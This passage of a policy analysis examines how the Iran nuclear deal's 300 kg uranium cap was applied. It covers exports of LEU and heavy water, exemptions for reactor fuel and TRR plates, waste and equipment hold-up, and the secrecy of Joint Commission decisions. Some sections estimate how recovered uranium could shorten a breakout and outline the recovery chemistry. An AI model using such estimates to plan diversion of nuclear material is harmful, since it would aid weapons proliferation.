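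Neither condition covers what the buyer does with the uranium afterwards. Kerry did not name a storage site in Russia. He based his case for the arrangement on Russia itself, which he described as a party to the deal with significant experience of moving and securing nuclear material. Stephen Mull, the State Department's coordinator for the deal, told a Senate committee in May 2016 that all participants had implemented the deal, according to Rauf's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*, a review published by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

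Where in Russia the uranium was stored made little difference to the cap. Russia already had nuclear weapons and did not need Iran's low-enriched uranium to make more. The more serious risk was that Russia might send the uranium back if relations between the parties broke down. Paragraph 57 did not forbid this. Any enriched uranium that returned would have counted toward the cap again, unless it came as exempt reactor fuel, but by then the cap might not have restrained anyone. The export route also depended on other governments continuing to allow the trade, which became a problem when the route later closed.

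### Heavy water in Oman

The parties were less strict about heavy water. A reactor that uses heavy water can run on natural uranium, and Iran had designed its original reactor at Arak to do so. The deal put Iran's needs at 130 tonnes until the rebuilt reactor was ready. Under paragraph 14, Iran would for 15 years make any excess "available for export to the international market" and deliver it to the international buyer.

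Iran soon exceeded the 130-tonne limit on heavy water. On 17 February 2016 the IAEA measured 130.9 tonnes. Inspectors had already sealed 20 tonnes for export, and a week later they confirmed that it had left, "bringing the stock of heavy water in Iran to below 130 metric tonnes". The agency was counting heavy water against the limit until it left Iran. That November the stock reached 130.1 tonnes, a week after the agency's Director General had raised his concerns with Iran. Iran told the agency that it would transfer 5 tonnes abroad, and Rauf cites reports that it then sent 11 tonnes to Oman.

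According to Albright and Stricker, the Joint Commission had decided by Implementation Day that Iran could export heavy water above the limit without having a buyer. Iran stored large amounts in Oman and kept control of them. Albright and Stricker called this a loophole because it let Iran effectively exceed the limit while the plant at Arak kept producing, at more than 25 tonnes a year instead of the expected 16. They argued that the arrangement rewarded Iran for overproducing. The United States bought 32 tonnes of the heavy water for $8.6 million, and Albright and Stricker said the purchase had disrupted a young North American supply chain and might legitimise Iran as a nuclear supplier.

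American officials defended their handling of the heavy water on other grounds. After the November excess, State Department spokesman Mark Toner stressed that Iran had "made no effort to hide this" and was taking steps to export the surplus. Moniz presented the American purchase as a signal to other buyers that Iran's heavy water met the required standard and that they could buy it. In the remarks Rauf quotes, neither man explained why heavy water that Iran still owned should count as exported.

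The wording gave the officials a better defence than the one they offered. Iran could say that the heavy water in Oman was available for export and that it would deliver once it had a buyer. The annex also describes the 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs, which makes it a less strict limit than the 300 kg cap. By 2017, according to Chin and Lincy, Iran was disputing that the 130-tonne limit was binding. A practical defence was that Iran had removed the core of its Arak reactor and filled it with concrete, so for the time being it had no large reactor in which to use the heavy water, wherever it was stored.

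A footnote in Albright and Stricker's report records a reviewer's further concern that if Iran could store heavy water abroad without a buyer, it might do the same with low-enriched uranium. The agreement's text makes that harder to justify, because paragraph 57 required Iran to complete a sale, not just make the uranium available. The Joint Commission could have set that requirement aside only by consensus, so the United States could have blocked the change.

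A foreign store of enriched uranium would also have posed a much greater risk than the heavy water in Oman. At about 100 kg of UF6 a month, Iran's permitted centrifuges could have filled the store with 1,200 kg in a year, slightly more than the 1,100 kg needed for one bomb. Iran could have fed returned uranium gas into the centrifuges at Natanz within days. To make a bomb using returned heavy water, it would have needed a reactor to put it in, and would then have had to run the reactor and extract plutonium from the fuel.

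## Reactor fuel that did not count

Reactor fuel is enriched uranium, so a literal reading of paragraph 56 would have left Iran unable to fuel its reactors. The deal called for Iran to rebuild the Arak reactor to run on uranium enriched to at most 3.67%. A full core would hold about 350 kg of UO2, which contains 308 kg of uranium, about 1.5 times the uranium the cap allowed. Bushehr, Iran's only operating nuclear power plant, needed far more, since a reactor of its size takes in roughly 20 tonnes of uranium at each refuelling.

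### Who made the fuel

Paragraph 59 of the annex that the EEAS published exempts reactor fuel on conditions that depend on who made it. The conditions are loosest for fuel assemblies (the bundles of rods or plates loaded into a reactor) that Russia designed, fabricated and licensed for a reactor it had supplied. The paragraph sets no limit on the quantity or enrichment of these assemblies, and no test of how easily Iran could extract the uranium.

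Fuel assemblies from other foreign makers were exempt from the cap if the supplier and the responsible Iranian authority certified that they met international standards. This exemption covered the first core for the rebuilt Arak reactor, which Iran and its foreign partners were to make outside the country. The certificate covered the quality of the fuel but not how hard it would be to recover the uranium.

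To be left out of the count, fuel made in Iran also needed a certificate, and a Technical Working Group under the Joint Commission had to find that Iran could not readily reconvert it into UF6. The group could also exempt powder and pellets, which the exemptions for foreign fuel did not cover. Without the exemption for powder and pellets, Iran could not have made a whole Arak core at once, because about two-thirds of the core would have reached the cap even if the country had no other enriched uranium.

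Iran would have needed the working group's approval to leave fuel it made for Russian-designed reactors out of the count, because Russia would not have fabricated that fuel. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Meets, Discusses Iran* (2017), Iran and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, signed a roadmap in January 2017 to carry out an earlier agreement on nuclear cooperation. Their plans had included a study of whether Iran could make such fuel.

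### "Readily reconverted into UF6"

A plant converts pure uranium dioxide into UF6 by reacting it with hydrogen fluoride to make uranium tetrafluoride (UF4), then reacting the UF4 with fluorine gas. The annex gives two examples of fuel that might be hard to convert this way. One contains impurities such as burnable poisons, which are neutron absorbers that fuel makers add to even out a reactor's power as the fuel burns. The other is in a chemical form that makes direct conversion "technically difficult without dissolution and purification".

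Dissolution and purification are ordinary steps in the fuel industry. An operator strips or cuts open the metal cladding, dissolves the fuel in nitric acid and mixes the solution with an organic solvent that takes up the uranium and leaves most impurities behind. The operator then converts the uranium back to oxide, and the oxide to UF6 by the usual route. These steps require time and equipment, but they recover nearly all the uranium.

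Burnable poisons may be a weaker obstacle than the annex implies. Gadolinium, a common one, forms a fluoride that stays solid at temperatures at which UF6 is a gas. It would contaminate the conversion equipment, but little of it would reach the centrifuges with the uranium. Aluminium would cause more trouble, because TRR fuel consists of thin plates of U3O8 powder mixed with aluminium, inside aluminium cladding. Converting a plate directly would use up large amounts of fluorine in reactions with the aluminium.

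The word "readily" in the test is hard to apply because the annex does not give a time, a quantity or a list of permitted equipment. Albright (2016), in *Update on Iran’s Stocks of 3.5 Percent Low Enriched Uranium*, argued for a strict reading under which exempt fuel must be very difficult to use in a breakout. He thought intermediate products from conversion plants should never qualify, since separating the uranium from them was "typically straightforward". His reading fits the purpose of the cap, but it would deny the exemption to most fresh fuel as well as powder, because a government in a hurry can also dissolve finished pellets. A loose reading would exempt almost anything that needed a step of wet chemistry. The working group would have had to choose a threshold between the two, most sensibly the time Iran would need to recover enough uranium for one bomb.

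There is no public sign that the group ever worked out the "objective technical criteria" for fuel that the annex gave it one year to produce. Albright and Stricker reported that the Joint Commission set the group up only in July 2016, and apparently also had it work on uranium left inside plant equipment. The decisions the Commission published in December 2016 and January 2017 contain no criteria for fuel. In the January decision, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 11 janvier 2017 envoyée à l’Agence* (2017), the Commission left Iran's concerns about the stockpile for its experts to consider. The IAEA's total for February 2017 still included fuel rods and assemblies. That December, IRNA (2017), Iran's state news agency, quoted the deputy foreign minister Abbas Araqchi as saying that the Commission had discussed the specifications of fuel that Iran would produce.

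Iran later went ahead without approval. In May 2024 it began converting 650 kg of UF6, enriched up to 5%, into oxide that it told the IAEA was for Arak fuel. The 650 kg of gas, which contained about 440 kg of uranium, was more than twice the cap, and the enrichment limit was 3.67%, but Iran had already stopped observing both limits.

### Five kilograms at a time

The Tehran Research Reactor needed separate rules because its fuel was much closer to weapon grade. Paragraph 58 let Iran keep near-20% uranium in finished fuel plates but barred it for 15 years from building or operating a plant to turn plates or scrap back into UF6.

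Iran also had unfinished plates. On 24 December 2015, four days before the ship left for Russia, the Joint Commission (2015) approved Iran's plan to send all of them abroad before Implementation Day, along with the "mini-plates" for targets. Targets are small pieces of uranium that a reactor irradiates to make medical isotopes. Iran would receive natural uranium in exchange and repay its value in proportion to the plates that came back.

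The plates could return in batches containing no more than 5 kg of U3O8. Iran could request the first immediately after Implementation Day. To get another, it had to make the previous batch into fuel elements or targets, irradiate them, and send abroad any new scrap that was not in plates. The IAEA would verify the work and notify both the Commission and the countries holding the remaining plates. A full batch contained about 4.2 kg of uranium, including 0.8 kg of uranium-235, so Iran would have needed some 30 batches to accumulate a significant quantity.

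The Commission made these terms stricter than the deal's. Under paragraph 60, if Iran could not buy TRR fuel, outside suppliers would deliver near-20% oxide in batches of about 5 kg, with each new batch available once Iran had mixed the last with aluminium. The December decision required Iran to finish and irradiate the fuel before receiving more near-20% uranium "in any form", which would include oxide supplied under paragraph 60. The Commission also extended the ban on conversion plants to "any component of a recovery line". Otherwise, Iran could have built the dissolving and purifying stages and claimed that they did not amount to a plant for making UF6.

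### One rem per hour

The decision also required Iran to irradiate all its finished TRR fuel before Implementation Day to at least 1 rem per hour, measured through air at one metre, and to keep it at or above that level for 15 years. A rem is a unit of radiation dose. Many countries limit radiation workers to an average of 2 rem a year, which a person standing a metre from fuel at that level would receive in two hours. Anyone handling the fuel would receive much more.

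Irradiation makes diversion harder because it leaves the plates full of fission products, the radioactive fragments of split uranium atoms. Workers need shielding or remote tools to cut and dissolve the plates, and they have to remove the fragments when they purify the uranium. Recovering uranium from an irradiated plate also counts as reprocessing, because the annex defines spent fuel to include "all types of irradiated fuel." Iran had promised not to reprocess spent fuel for 15 years, except for targets used to make medical and industrial isotopes.

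One rem per hour is still a low barrier for a government. Security rules for nuclear material commonly treat fuel as self-protecting against theft only at about 100 rem per hour at one metre. At 1 rem per hour, someone would need weeks of exposure at that distance to receive a dose likely to kill. Iran also had shielded workspace at the TRR. The deal generally limited hot cells, shielded rooms for handling radioactive material by remote control, to 6 cubic metres. In January 2016 the Joint Commission (2016) let Iran keep using two at the reactor, each about 16 cubic metres, for isotope work under IAEA verification. Albright and Stricker warned that Iran could misuse its large cells for secret, mostly small-scale separation of plutonium, and the same cells could hold equipment for dissolving irradiated plates.

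Fuel can also drop below the threshold in storage. After a short irradiation, the radiation from fission products falls roughly 16-fold for every tenfold increase in time. A plate assembly that gives 16 rem per hour ten days after it leaves the reactor would give about 1 rem per hour after a hundred days. Radiation from fuel that has spent longer in the reactor falls more slowly, because the fuel has built up more caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years. Albright and Stricker noted that Iran had only lightly irradiated much of its TRR fuel. To keep such fuel above the threshold, Iran would have to put it back in the reactor from time to time, and the decision required it to do so "as necessary".

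In August 2024 the IAEA found that one control assembly, a type that leaves room for a control rod, no longer met the threshold. It began counting the assembly's uranium in the enriched uranium stockpile again. The amount was tiny, probably about 1 kg, but the case shows that the exemption could be reversed.

The test is a poor measure of how much uranium remains. By a rough estimate, a TRR assembly that has split only about two grams of its uranium-235 contains enough caesium-137 to stay above 1 rem per hour for 15 years. A standard assembly starts with about 270 grams, so fuel could pass the test for the whole period with more than 99% of its uranium-235 intact.

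### Irradiated low-enriched uranium

On 18 December 2016 the Commission applied the same threshold to uranium enriched to at most 3.67% that Iran had tested or irradiated in the TRR. The decision covered this material in any form, including pellets, fuel pins, assemblies, targets and mini-plates. The material did not count against the cap as long as the IAEA confirmed that its dose rate stayed at or above 1 rem per hour at one metre during the 15 years after Implementation Day. The IAEA's *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l’Agence* (2017) reproduces the decision in French.

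The deal already allowed Iran to test fuel in the TRR, which Iran had to do before it could make fuel for Arak. Under the new rule, test pieces no longer counted toward the 300-kilogram cap. The Commission made this rule under its general power to give guidance, and the decision requires neither a certificate nor a finding by the Technical Working Group. Iranian-made fuel could therefore be excluded from the count without meeting the criteria, which were still unfinished.

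The decision sets no maximum quantity either, though the small reactor could hold only a limited amount at once. It is also unclear how the test would work for very small items. A typical fuel pellet weighs several grams and contains about a quarter of a gram of uranium-235 at 3.67%. By the same rough estimate, a single pellet could not stay above the threshold for years even if the reactor split all of its uranium-235. Either Iran would have had to irradiate single pellets repeatedly or the inspectors would have had to measure many together, and the published text does not specify which.

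### What Iran could still have recovered

The table compares quantities of fuel with the feed needed for one bomb, again assuming that the tails hold 0.3% uranium-235. A bomb takes about 740 kg of uranium at 3.67%, or 128 kg at just under 20%. The Bushehr row assumes 3.67% fuel, and the row for fresh assemblies assumes 72 grams of uranium per plate, the amount in Iran's own scrap plates. The figures do not allow for uranium lost during recovery.

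| Fuel | Uranium | Uranium-235 | Bombs' worth of feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 5 kg batch of U3O8 for the TRR | 4.2 kg | 0.8 kg | 0.03 |
| 13 fresh TRR assemblies that Iran had yet to irradiate in August 2024 | 17 kg | 3.4 kg | 0.14 |
| All TRR fuel items in Iran in November 2015 | 139 kg | 27 kg | 1.1 |
| One core for the rebuilt Arak reactor | 308 kg | 11 kg | 0.4 |
| One refuelling of Bushehr | about 20 tonnes | about 730 kg | 27 |

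The TRR fuel was the most dangerous per kilogram. Once Iran had converted 128 kg of the fuel's uranium to UF6, the remaining enrichment would have taken about 520 SWU, or five weeks with 5,060 IR-1s. Recovering the uranium would therefore have caused most of the delay. Iran has shown that it can do the chemistry on a small scale. IAEA (2021) reported that Iran had dissolved six unirradiated scrap plates at Esfahan, containing 0.43 kg of uranium enriched up to 20%, and turned the uranium into ammonium uranyl carbonate, an intermediate that can be made into oxide. Iran said it would use the uranium in targets for medical isotopes.

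Iran has also taken near-20% uranium through most of the remaining steps toward UF6. According to another IAEA report (2021), inspectors verified on 6 July 2021 that Iran had moved 0.46 kg of uranium as the carbonate to a second plant to make UO2, which Iran planned to convert to UF4 and then to metal. NDTV's *Iranian Progress On Uranium Metal Despite Western Objections* (2021), quoting the agency, reported that by 14 August Iran had used 257 grams of uranium as UF4 to make 200 grams of metal. UF4 is one step short of UF6, and Iran had already produced hundreds of tonnes of natural UF6.

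Enough uranium for one bomb would take about 1,800 TRR plates, 300 times the number Iran dissolved in 2021. A line that handled 60 plates a day could process them in a month, but building one would take time, and irradiated plates would need a shielded line. A ban on parts of a recovery line was therefore as important as the radiation threshold. If Iran had secretly prepared the equipment, it might have recovered the uranium and enriched it within a few months. Starting from the capped stock would have taken about ten and a half months at the same centrifuge output.

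Chemical form is less of a barrier to using low-enriched fuel in a bomb than it might seem, because the difficulty is getting enough of it. Iran would have needed the fuel from more than two Arak cores to make one bomb, but only about two fresh Bushehr assemblies. A kilogram of uranium in a Russian pellet yields as much UF6 as a kilogram in an Iranian one, and the exemption for Russian fuel did not require the fuel to be irradiated or in a chemical form that was hard to convert.

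The protection for that fuel was mainly political and practical. Russia could stop deliveries, Iran would lose electricity if it diverted fuel from its only nuclear power plant, and inspectors can count and seal large assemblies far more easily than they can measure powder. Enriching the recovered uranium would also have taken 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges about four and a half months, on top of the time for dismantling and conversion. These protections would have been weakest in a crisis in which Iran had decided to give up the reactor and expel the inspectors. After use in the reactor, the fuel would have been intensely radioactive and its remaining uranium would have been poor feed for enrichment. Iran had also said it intended to send spent fuel abroad.

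Counting Bushehr's fuel against the cap was impractical because one refuelling would have exceeded the cap about a hundredfold. The negotiators could have limited how much fresh fuel Iran held at once, as they did with the 5 kg batches for the TRR. But each delivery to Bushehr would still have had to be large enough to refuel a power reactor, and the plant would have had no reserve if a shipment came late.

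## Waste, contamination and material stuck in equipment

Plants that process uranium never recover all of it. Some sticks to the walls of pipes and tanks, some ends up in filters, sludge and cleaning cloths, and some stays in laboratories. By January 2016 Iran had been enriching uranium for almost ten years. The deal exempted certain reactor fuel from the 300 kg cap but had no rule for these residues. The Joint Commission, whose members decided such questions by consensus, dealt with most of the residues on 6 January 2016, ten days before Implementation Day. It took another year to deal with the uranium stuck inside the Enriched UO2 Powder Plant (EUPP).

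### The decision of 6 January 2016

Iran told the Commission what it planned to do with certain material containing enriched uranium, and the Commission approved the plan with conditions. The IAEA later circulated the decision.

Paragraph 1 excludes solid, weakly radioactive waste contaminated with LEU from the count, including equivalent waste that Iran would produce in future. At a uranium plant, such waste includes used filters, gloves and discarded parts. In return, Iran could not, for 15 years, build or operate any facility, or part of one, capable of recovering LEU from solid waste. It also had to store the waste under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection. The paragraph sets no enrichment limit of its own, and LEU means uranium enriched to less than 20%, so contaminated waste from Iran's work on near-20% fuel could apparently qualify.

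Paragraph 2 does the same for liquid waste and sludge, with a matching 15-year ban, but only where the uranium is enriched to at most 3.67%. The tighter limit makes sense because recovering uranium from waste usually starts with dissolving it, and with a liquid that step is already done. Iran could solidify the waste for long-term storage, for example in cement, as long as the process did not separate out the uranium.

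Paragraph 3 excludes near-20% uranium left as contamination in laboratories, if Iran had told the IAEA that the facility handled such uranium. It does not ban recovery of this uranium or set rules for storing it. In July 2015 the Institute for Science and International Security argued that Iran should send near-20% scrap, waste and in-process material abroad before Implementation Day, and Kerry said in December that all near-20% material outside fuel plates had gone. The amount left as contamination was probably small. IAEA figures for November 2015, before the ship sailed, imply that about 53 kg of near-20% uranium was in process or in waste, and laboratory contamination can have been only part of that.

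Paragraph 4 covers the equipment in which Iran had converted near-20% UF6 to oxide. Before Implementation Day, Iran was to run depleted uranium through it until the enriched uranium stuck inside, known as hold-up, was at 3.67% or less. Whatever then remained was deemed unrecoverable. This dilution is hard to undo because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical processes, so only enrichment can separate them again. Diluting a kilogram at 19.75% to 3.67% takes nearly 5 kg of tails at 0.3%, and diluting it to the natural level would take about 46 kg. The Commission accepted 3.67%, so the equipment could still contain enriched uranium afterwards. The paragraph doesn't cover the uranium that came out during the flushing. Under the deal's other terms, Iran would have had to dilute or export any of it above 3.67%, and count the rest toward the cap unless it diluted that to the natural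 level.

Paragraph 5 lets Iran keep laboratory standards, reference sources and safeguards samples. Inspectors need these because an instrument that measures enrichment has to be checked against uranium of known enrichment. The limits are 6 kg of uranium enriched to 5% and 1 kg near 20%, which together contain at most half a kilogram of uranium-235, or 2% of a significant quantity. In November 2015 Iran held 0.6 kg of near-20% UF6 as reference samples, within the 1 kg limit.

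Those 6 kg and 1 kg are the only quantities in the decision. It does not limit the waste or the contamination, and it gives no figure for how much of either existed in January 2016. Because the wording on future waste is open-ended, the excluded amount could grow for as long as Iran kept enriching. In The Jerusalem Post's *White House slams report of secret Iran deal exemptions*, Albright said that the LEU exemptions were permanent and would not count "now or in the future".

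### What "unrecoverable" meant

The decision applies the word "unrecoverable" to the waste, the contamination and the flushed equipment, but does not define it. It does not specify a test, such as a concentration below which recovery is impractical, or who would carry one out. Albright and Stricker, in *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*, asked who had decided that the LEU was unusable and on what technical basis. The published text shows that the Commission decided, but does not give the technical basis.

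Engineers seldom give a yes or no answer to whether uranium in waste is recoverable. Commercial fuel factories recover it from scrap, and from some kinds of ash and sludge, when the uranium is worth more than the cost of the work, and throw the rest away. A factory manager and a government in a crisis would therefore judge the same drum of sludge differently.

The IAEA's rules already had similar categories. Its standard safeguards agreement lets the agency release material from safeguards once it is "practicably irrecoverable". A separate category, retained waste, covers material that an operator considers unrecoverable for now but keeps in storage. The waste excluded from Iran's cap looks more like retained waste, because the Commission required Iran to keep storing it under safeguards, which meant inspectors still had to track it.

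That arrangement gave Iran a reason to classify material as waste rather than scrap. In February 2017 the IAEA's total still included uranium in scrap, the leftovers from making powder and pellets that an operator normally recycles, but it excluded the same uranium in waste. The ban on recovery weakened that incentive, because Iran could not lawfully get the uranium back once it had discarded it as waste. To keep LEU outside the cap this way, Iran would have had to give up using it for 15 years, or until it broke the deal.

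### Uranium stuck in the powder plant

The January 2016 decision did not mention the EUPP. Paragraph 4 applied only to equipment that had handled near-20% uranium, whereas the EUPP had processed gas enriched to at most 5%. The uranium in its pipes and tanks was not waste either, since an operator could in principle push it through the line and recover it as oxide powder. According to Albright and Stricker, this uranium therefore counted against the cap from Implementation Day.

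In the summer of 2015, American officials told the Institute that Iran would empty the plant and either send all the LEU abroad or dilute it to natural uranium. Iran had cleared out much of it by Implementation Day, but 248 kg never came out as powder. Albright and Stricker estimated that 100 to 200 kg of LEU was still in the process lines and tanks. They do not give the basis for the estimate or specify whether it is a mass of uranium or of UF6. If it is a mass of uranium, the remaining 50 to 150 kg was presumably waste, scrap or measurement error.

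The hold-up used up room under the cap that Iran wanted for new production. If 100 kg of uranium was stuck in the EUPP, Iran could hold only about 103 kg elsewhere, equivalent to 152 kg of UF6 or about six weeks' output from its permitted centrifuges. If 200 kg was stuck, it could hold almost none elsewhere. In May 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran’s Stocks of 3.5 Percent Low Enriched Uranium, Rev. 1* warned that Iran might be seeking an exemption for LEU it had already produced. In July Vladimir Voronkov, Russia's ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, told the news agency TASS that uranium had accumulated "in the pipes and other devices" during enrichment and that the amount discovered exceeded the 300 kg limit. The Commission met in Vienna on 19 July, and that month it set up a working group to look at the question.

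The JCPOA Joint Commission settled the matter on 10 January 2017 in its *Decision of the Joint Commission Established by the Joint Comprehensive Plan of* (2017). Iran would feed depleted uranium through two parts of the plant, the section that converts uranyl fluoride solution to uranium dioxide and the system for processing scrap, until the output from each was "at the level of natural uranium or less". The IAEA would verify the result. The LEU still inside would then be deemed unrecoverable and leave the count, provided that for 15 years from Implementation Day Iran did not build or operate a facility capable of recovering it. Iran also had to dilute any enriched uranium in the output to the natural level. Neither the estimated hold-up nor the output would count while the work was under way, for up to 120 days from its start. If Iran later put enriched uranium through the plant again, it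 could use the same procedure on the new hold-up.

A simple model shows why Iran needed the 120-day window. Suppose that the equipment holds 100 kg of uranium at 3.5%, and that it mixes perfectly with depleted uranium at 0.3% as Iran feeds it in. The output then always has the same enrichment as the uranium still inside, which falls as

x = 0.3% + 3.2% · e^(−m/100)

where m is the number of kilograms fed in so far. The output reaches the natural level of 0.71% after about 205 kg. By then Iran would have collected 205 kg of uranium at an average of 1.7%. The cap counted mass and ignored enrichment, so this output alone would have filled the whole 202.8 kg allowance, although it contained no more uranium-235 than the original hold-up. Iran would have needed another 475 kg or so of depleted uranium to bring the output down to the natural level. Without the window, cleaning the plant would have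 put Iran over the cap unless it diluted the output as it went along. The time allowed was generous. In late 2015 the plant had produced about 35 kg of uranium a week as powder, and at that rate the flushing would take six weeks.

Enriched and depleted uranium mix less completely in real equipment than in the model. In *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran’s Hold Up Material*, Albright gave the amount stuck in equipment as "reportedly" 100 kg and asked why a ban on recovering it was needed if the dilution worked. No chemical process can separate enriched and depleted uranium once they have mixed completely. He suspected that the output might contain lumps of LEU that Iran could pick out later.

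The wording of the decision suggests another explanation. It required the IAEA to check the uranium that came out and banned recovery of the uranium left inside. A crust on the wall of a tank, or powder in a dead end of pipe, might hardly touch the depleted uranium flowing past it. The output could then test as natural while some LEU stayed inside, covered only by the recovery ban. Albright nevertheless thought the procedure was better than the treatment of the waste, which Iran did not have to dilute. The target was also stricter than the one for the near-20% equipment a year earlier, where 3.67% was enough.

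The next total that the IAEA published, in February 2017, was 101.7 kg of uranium. The decision's effect on that figure is hard to measure because there was nothing to compare it with. Bauer and Clawson (2017) complained in *More Information Is Needed to Evaluate Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, published on the day of the decision, that the IAEA no longer reported Iran's current low-enriched inventory. If the February total left out about 100 kg of uranium in the EUPP, counting it would have brought the stock to about 202 kg, just under the cap. If the 100 kg was a mass of UF6, the total would have been about 170 kg. The February figure did include some uranium in process lines, so it may already have included part of the hold-up. If the hold-up was 200 kg, the high estimate, counting all of it would have put Iran over the limit.

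### Whether Iran could have used it

Albright and Stricker argued that the exemptions mattered because Iran might recover the LEU during a breakout, using fairly simple chemistry, and so shorten the breakout. They wrote that Iran might sincerely regard the material as worthless in peacetime, but that a government making highly enriched uranium as a national priority could decide otherwise and devote considerable effort to recovering it.

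The Obama administration replied that the excluded uranium was of no use for a bomb. At a State Department (2016) briefing on 1 September, the spokesman John Kirby repeatedly described the cap as a limit on "usable" LEU. He said the Commission had allowed nothing above the limits that Iran "could use in a breakout scenario". *The Real Problem with Iran's Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy*, by the Wisconsin Project, a Washington group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, made a similar technical argument that LEU in waste cannot go through a centrifuge and so had minimal effect on breakout time unless Iran recovered it. It added that Iran would have had to report the recovery to the IAEA.

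How much difference recovery would have made depends on the quantity, which has only been roughly estimated. A former IAEA safeguards official with direct experience of Iran's LEU waste told Albright and Stricker that the uranium in it could exceed 100 kg, perhaps by a wide margin. He thought most of it was in sludge and in the chemical traps that catch stray gas at enrichment plants. Albright and Stricker put this at roughly 1% of the 16,000 kg of UF6 that Iran had produced, which would be 160 kg of UF6, or 108 kg of uranium. They called the estimate preliminary and said it needed more work.

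Press reports gave a similar number but described it differently. The Financial Tribune's *No JCPOA Ban on Nuclear Waste Storage*, drawing on the Associated Press, reported that Iran had more than 100 kg of "liquid or solid waste containing low-enriched uranium" when the deal was agreed. RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016) repeated this. The reporters probably meant the weight of the uranium in the waste, although the wording literally gives the weight of the waste itself, which might contain very little uranium. A hundred kilograms of sludge would not fill a single 200-litre drum, and a programme that had processed tonnes of uranium must have produced more waste than that.

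On the assumptions used for the cap, each extra 100 kg of UF6 would shorten a breakout by about three weeks. Recovering all 160 kg from the waste would save Iran about five weeks out of ten and a half months, and the actual saving would be smaller because recovery from dirty sludge would be incomplete. That is a real reduction in breakout time, but it is smaller than the uncertainty about how well Iran's centrifuges worked, which alone could move the estimate by two months or more. Defenders who called the amounts too small to matter were roughly right about the waste, although they had published no figures to support the claim when they made it. The EUPP's hold-up was more serious. Measured as uranium, 100 to 200 kg would have shortened a breakout by another five to nine weeks, and this material was cleaner and easier to extract. The Commission made Iran dilute it.

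Waste cannot go into a centrifuge, but Iran would not have had to recover the uranium in it before starting to enrich. It could have processed the waste while enriching natural uranium and the gas it already had. The recovered LEU would still have helped if it reached the centrifuges at almost any point in the ten months. A rule requiring Iran to report recovery to the IAEA would not have slowed it down once it had decided to expel the inspectors.

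The 15-year ban on recovery facilities was a better protection. Because Iran could not lawfully have the equipment ready in advance, it would have had to start building a recovery line when the breakout began, or in secret before it. If building and running the line took as long as the enrichment, the waste would have contributed nothing. The words "or part of a facility" also prevented Iran from installing the dissolving tanks first and the rest later. But paragraph 3 has no such ban for the near-20% contamination, the most valuable material per kilogram. Iran had separately agreed not to build a line for converting near-20% plates and scrap to UF6, though it is unclear whether that covered laboratory contamination.

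### How the decisions became public

The Commission used its right to keep its work confidential for most of 2016. Albright and Stricker's *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*, published on 1 September, was the first public account of the January decision and relied on unnamed officials. Landay (2016) wrote in the Reuters article *U.S., others agreed to 'secret' exemptions for Iran after nuclear deal* that the news agency could not independently verify the claims.

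Kirby refused to confirm or deny the reported exemptions at that day's briefing. He said the Commission's work was confidential and that he was not privy to it, but also that it had allowed no "loosening" and no "exceptions". Reporters noticed that he would not say the same of "exemptions". According to Albright and Stricker, officials had told them before publication to use the word "exemptions" and not "exceptions". One reporter read out the sentence in the deal that sets the cap and pointed out that it does not include the word "usable". Kirby answered that Iran had not exceeded the 300 kg limit. Asked whether that was true of LEU in any form, he said he had already answered the question.

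The administration and its critics also disagreed about what Congress knew. Albright and Stricker wrote that the administration had confidentially told Congress about the key decisions on Implementation Day. Landay quotes a White House official as saying that the administration had briefed Congress "frequently and comprehensively" on the Commission's work. Senator Bob Menendez, a senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee and a leading critic of the deal, told Landay that he had not known of the exemptions or been briefed on them. Congressional sources told the Wisconsin Project that members of the Senate Intelligence Committee had not been briefed either.

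These accounts may be compatible. Albright told Landay that the details were in confidential documents sent to Capitol Hill on 16 January, but senators could have had access to those documents in a secure reading room without being told what they contained. Even by the administration's account, Congress learned of the decision on the day sanctions relief began, ten days after the Commission made it.

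The documents came out on 23 December 2016, two days after the EU, as the Commission's coordinator, sent eight of them to the IAEA. The agency posted those eight as information circular INFCIRC/907. Iran's Foreign Ministry also put seven on its website in English on 23 December. According to IRNA's *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016), it did so to prevent "baseless reports" in the Western media. In September the Wisconsin Project had predicted that Iran would surely object to more openness. Two officials from one of the negotiating countries, cited in the AP account in the Financial Tribune, suggested that the parties wanted to show unity while members of the US Congress were attacking the deal. The incoming Trump administration had also signalled that it might leave the deal.

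Publication settled some of the claims in Albright and Stricker's report and left others where they were.

| Claim | Basis in 2016 | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission excluded waste contaminated with LEU | Unnamed officials | Confirmed, with conditions |
| It excluded near-20% laboratory contamination as unrecoverable | Unnamed officials | Confirmed |
| It let Iran keep 19 large hot cells | Unnamed officials | Confirmed |
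| LEU held up in the EUPP still counted in 2016 | Albright and Stricker, no source named | Consistent with the January 2017 decision |
| 100 to 200 kg of LEU remained in the EUPP | Albright and Stricker, no source named | No official figure |
| Uranium in the excluded waste could exceed 100 kg | One former IAEA official, not named | No official figure |
| Without the exclusions, Iran would have been over the 300 kg cap | One senior official, not named | Not settled |

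The last claim was the most damaging to the administration. It is at least plausible, but the published quantities are too vague to test it. If the EUPP held 100 kg of uranium and the waste held 108 kg, the two together slightly exceeded 202.8 kg, even without any gas in cylinders. But if the 100 kg was a mass of UF6, the total falls to about 176 kg, and Iran could have complied by holding very little else. Voronkov's remark to TASS comes closest to confirmation from a named official, but he was speaking six months later, about uranium in equipment and not waste.

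Secrecy also misled people who were trying to be fair. In September 2016 the Washington Institute's *Obama Team Makes Defensible Actions on Iran Look Suspicious* said the Commission had excluded uranium left in Iran's enrichment machinery, which the deal explicitly counts. The five paragraphs cover waste, contamination, laboratory samples and one set of conversion equipment, but not enrichment machinery. The article also noted that every Commission action then known had favoured Iran. The documents released in December included the decision on reactor fuel plates, which had set stricter terms than the deal itself, so the earlier pattern partly reflected what officials had chosen to leak.

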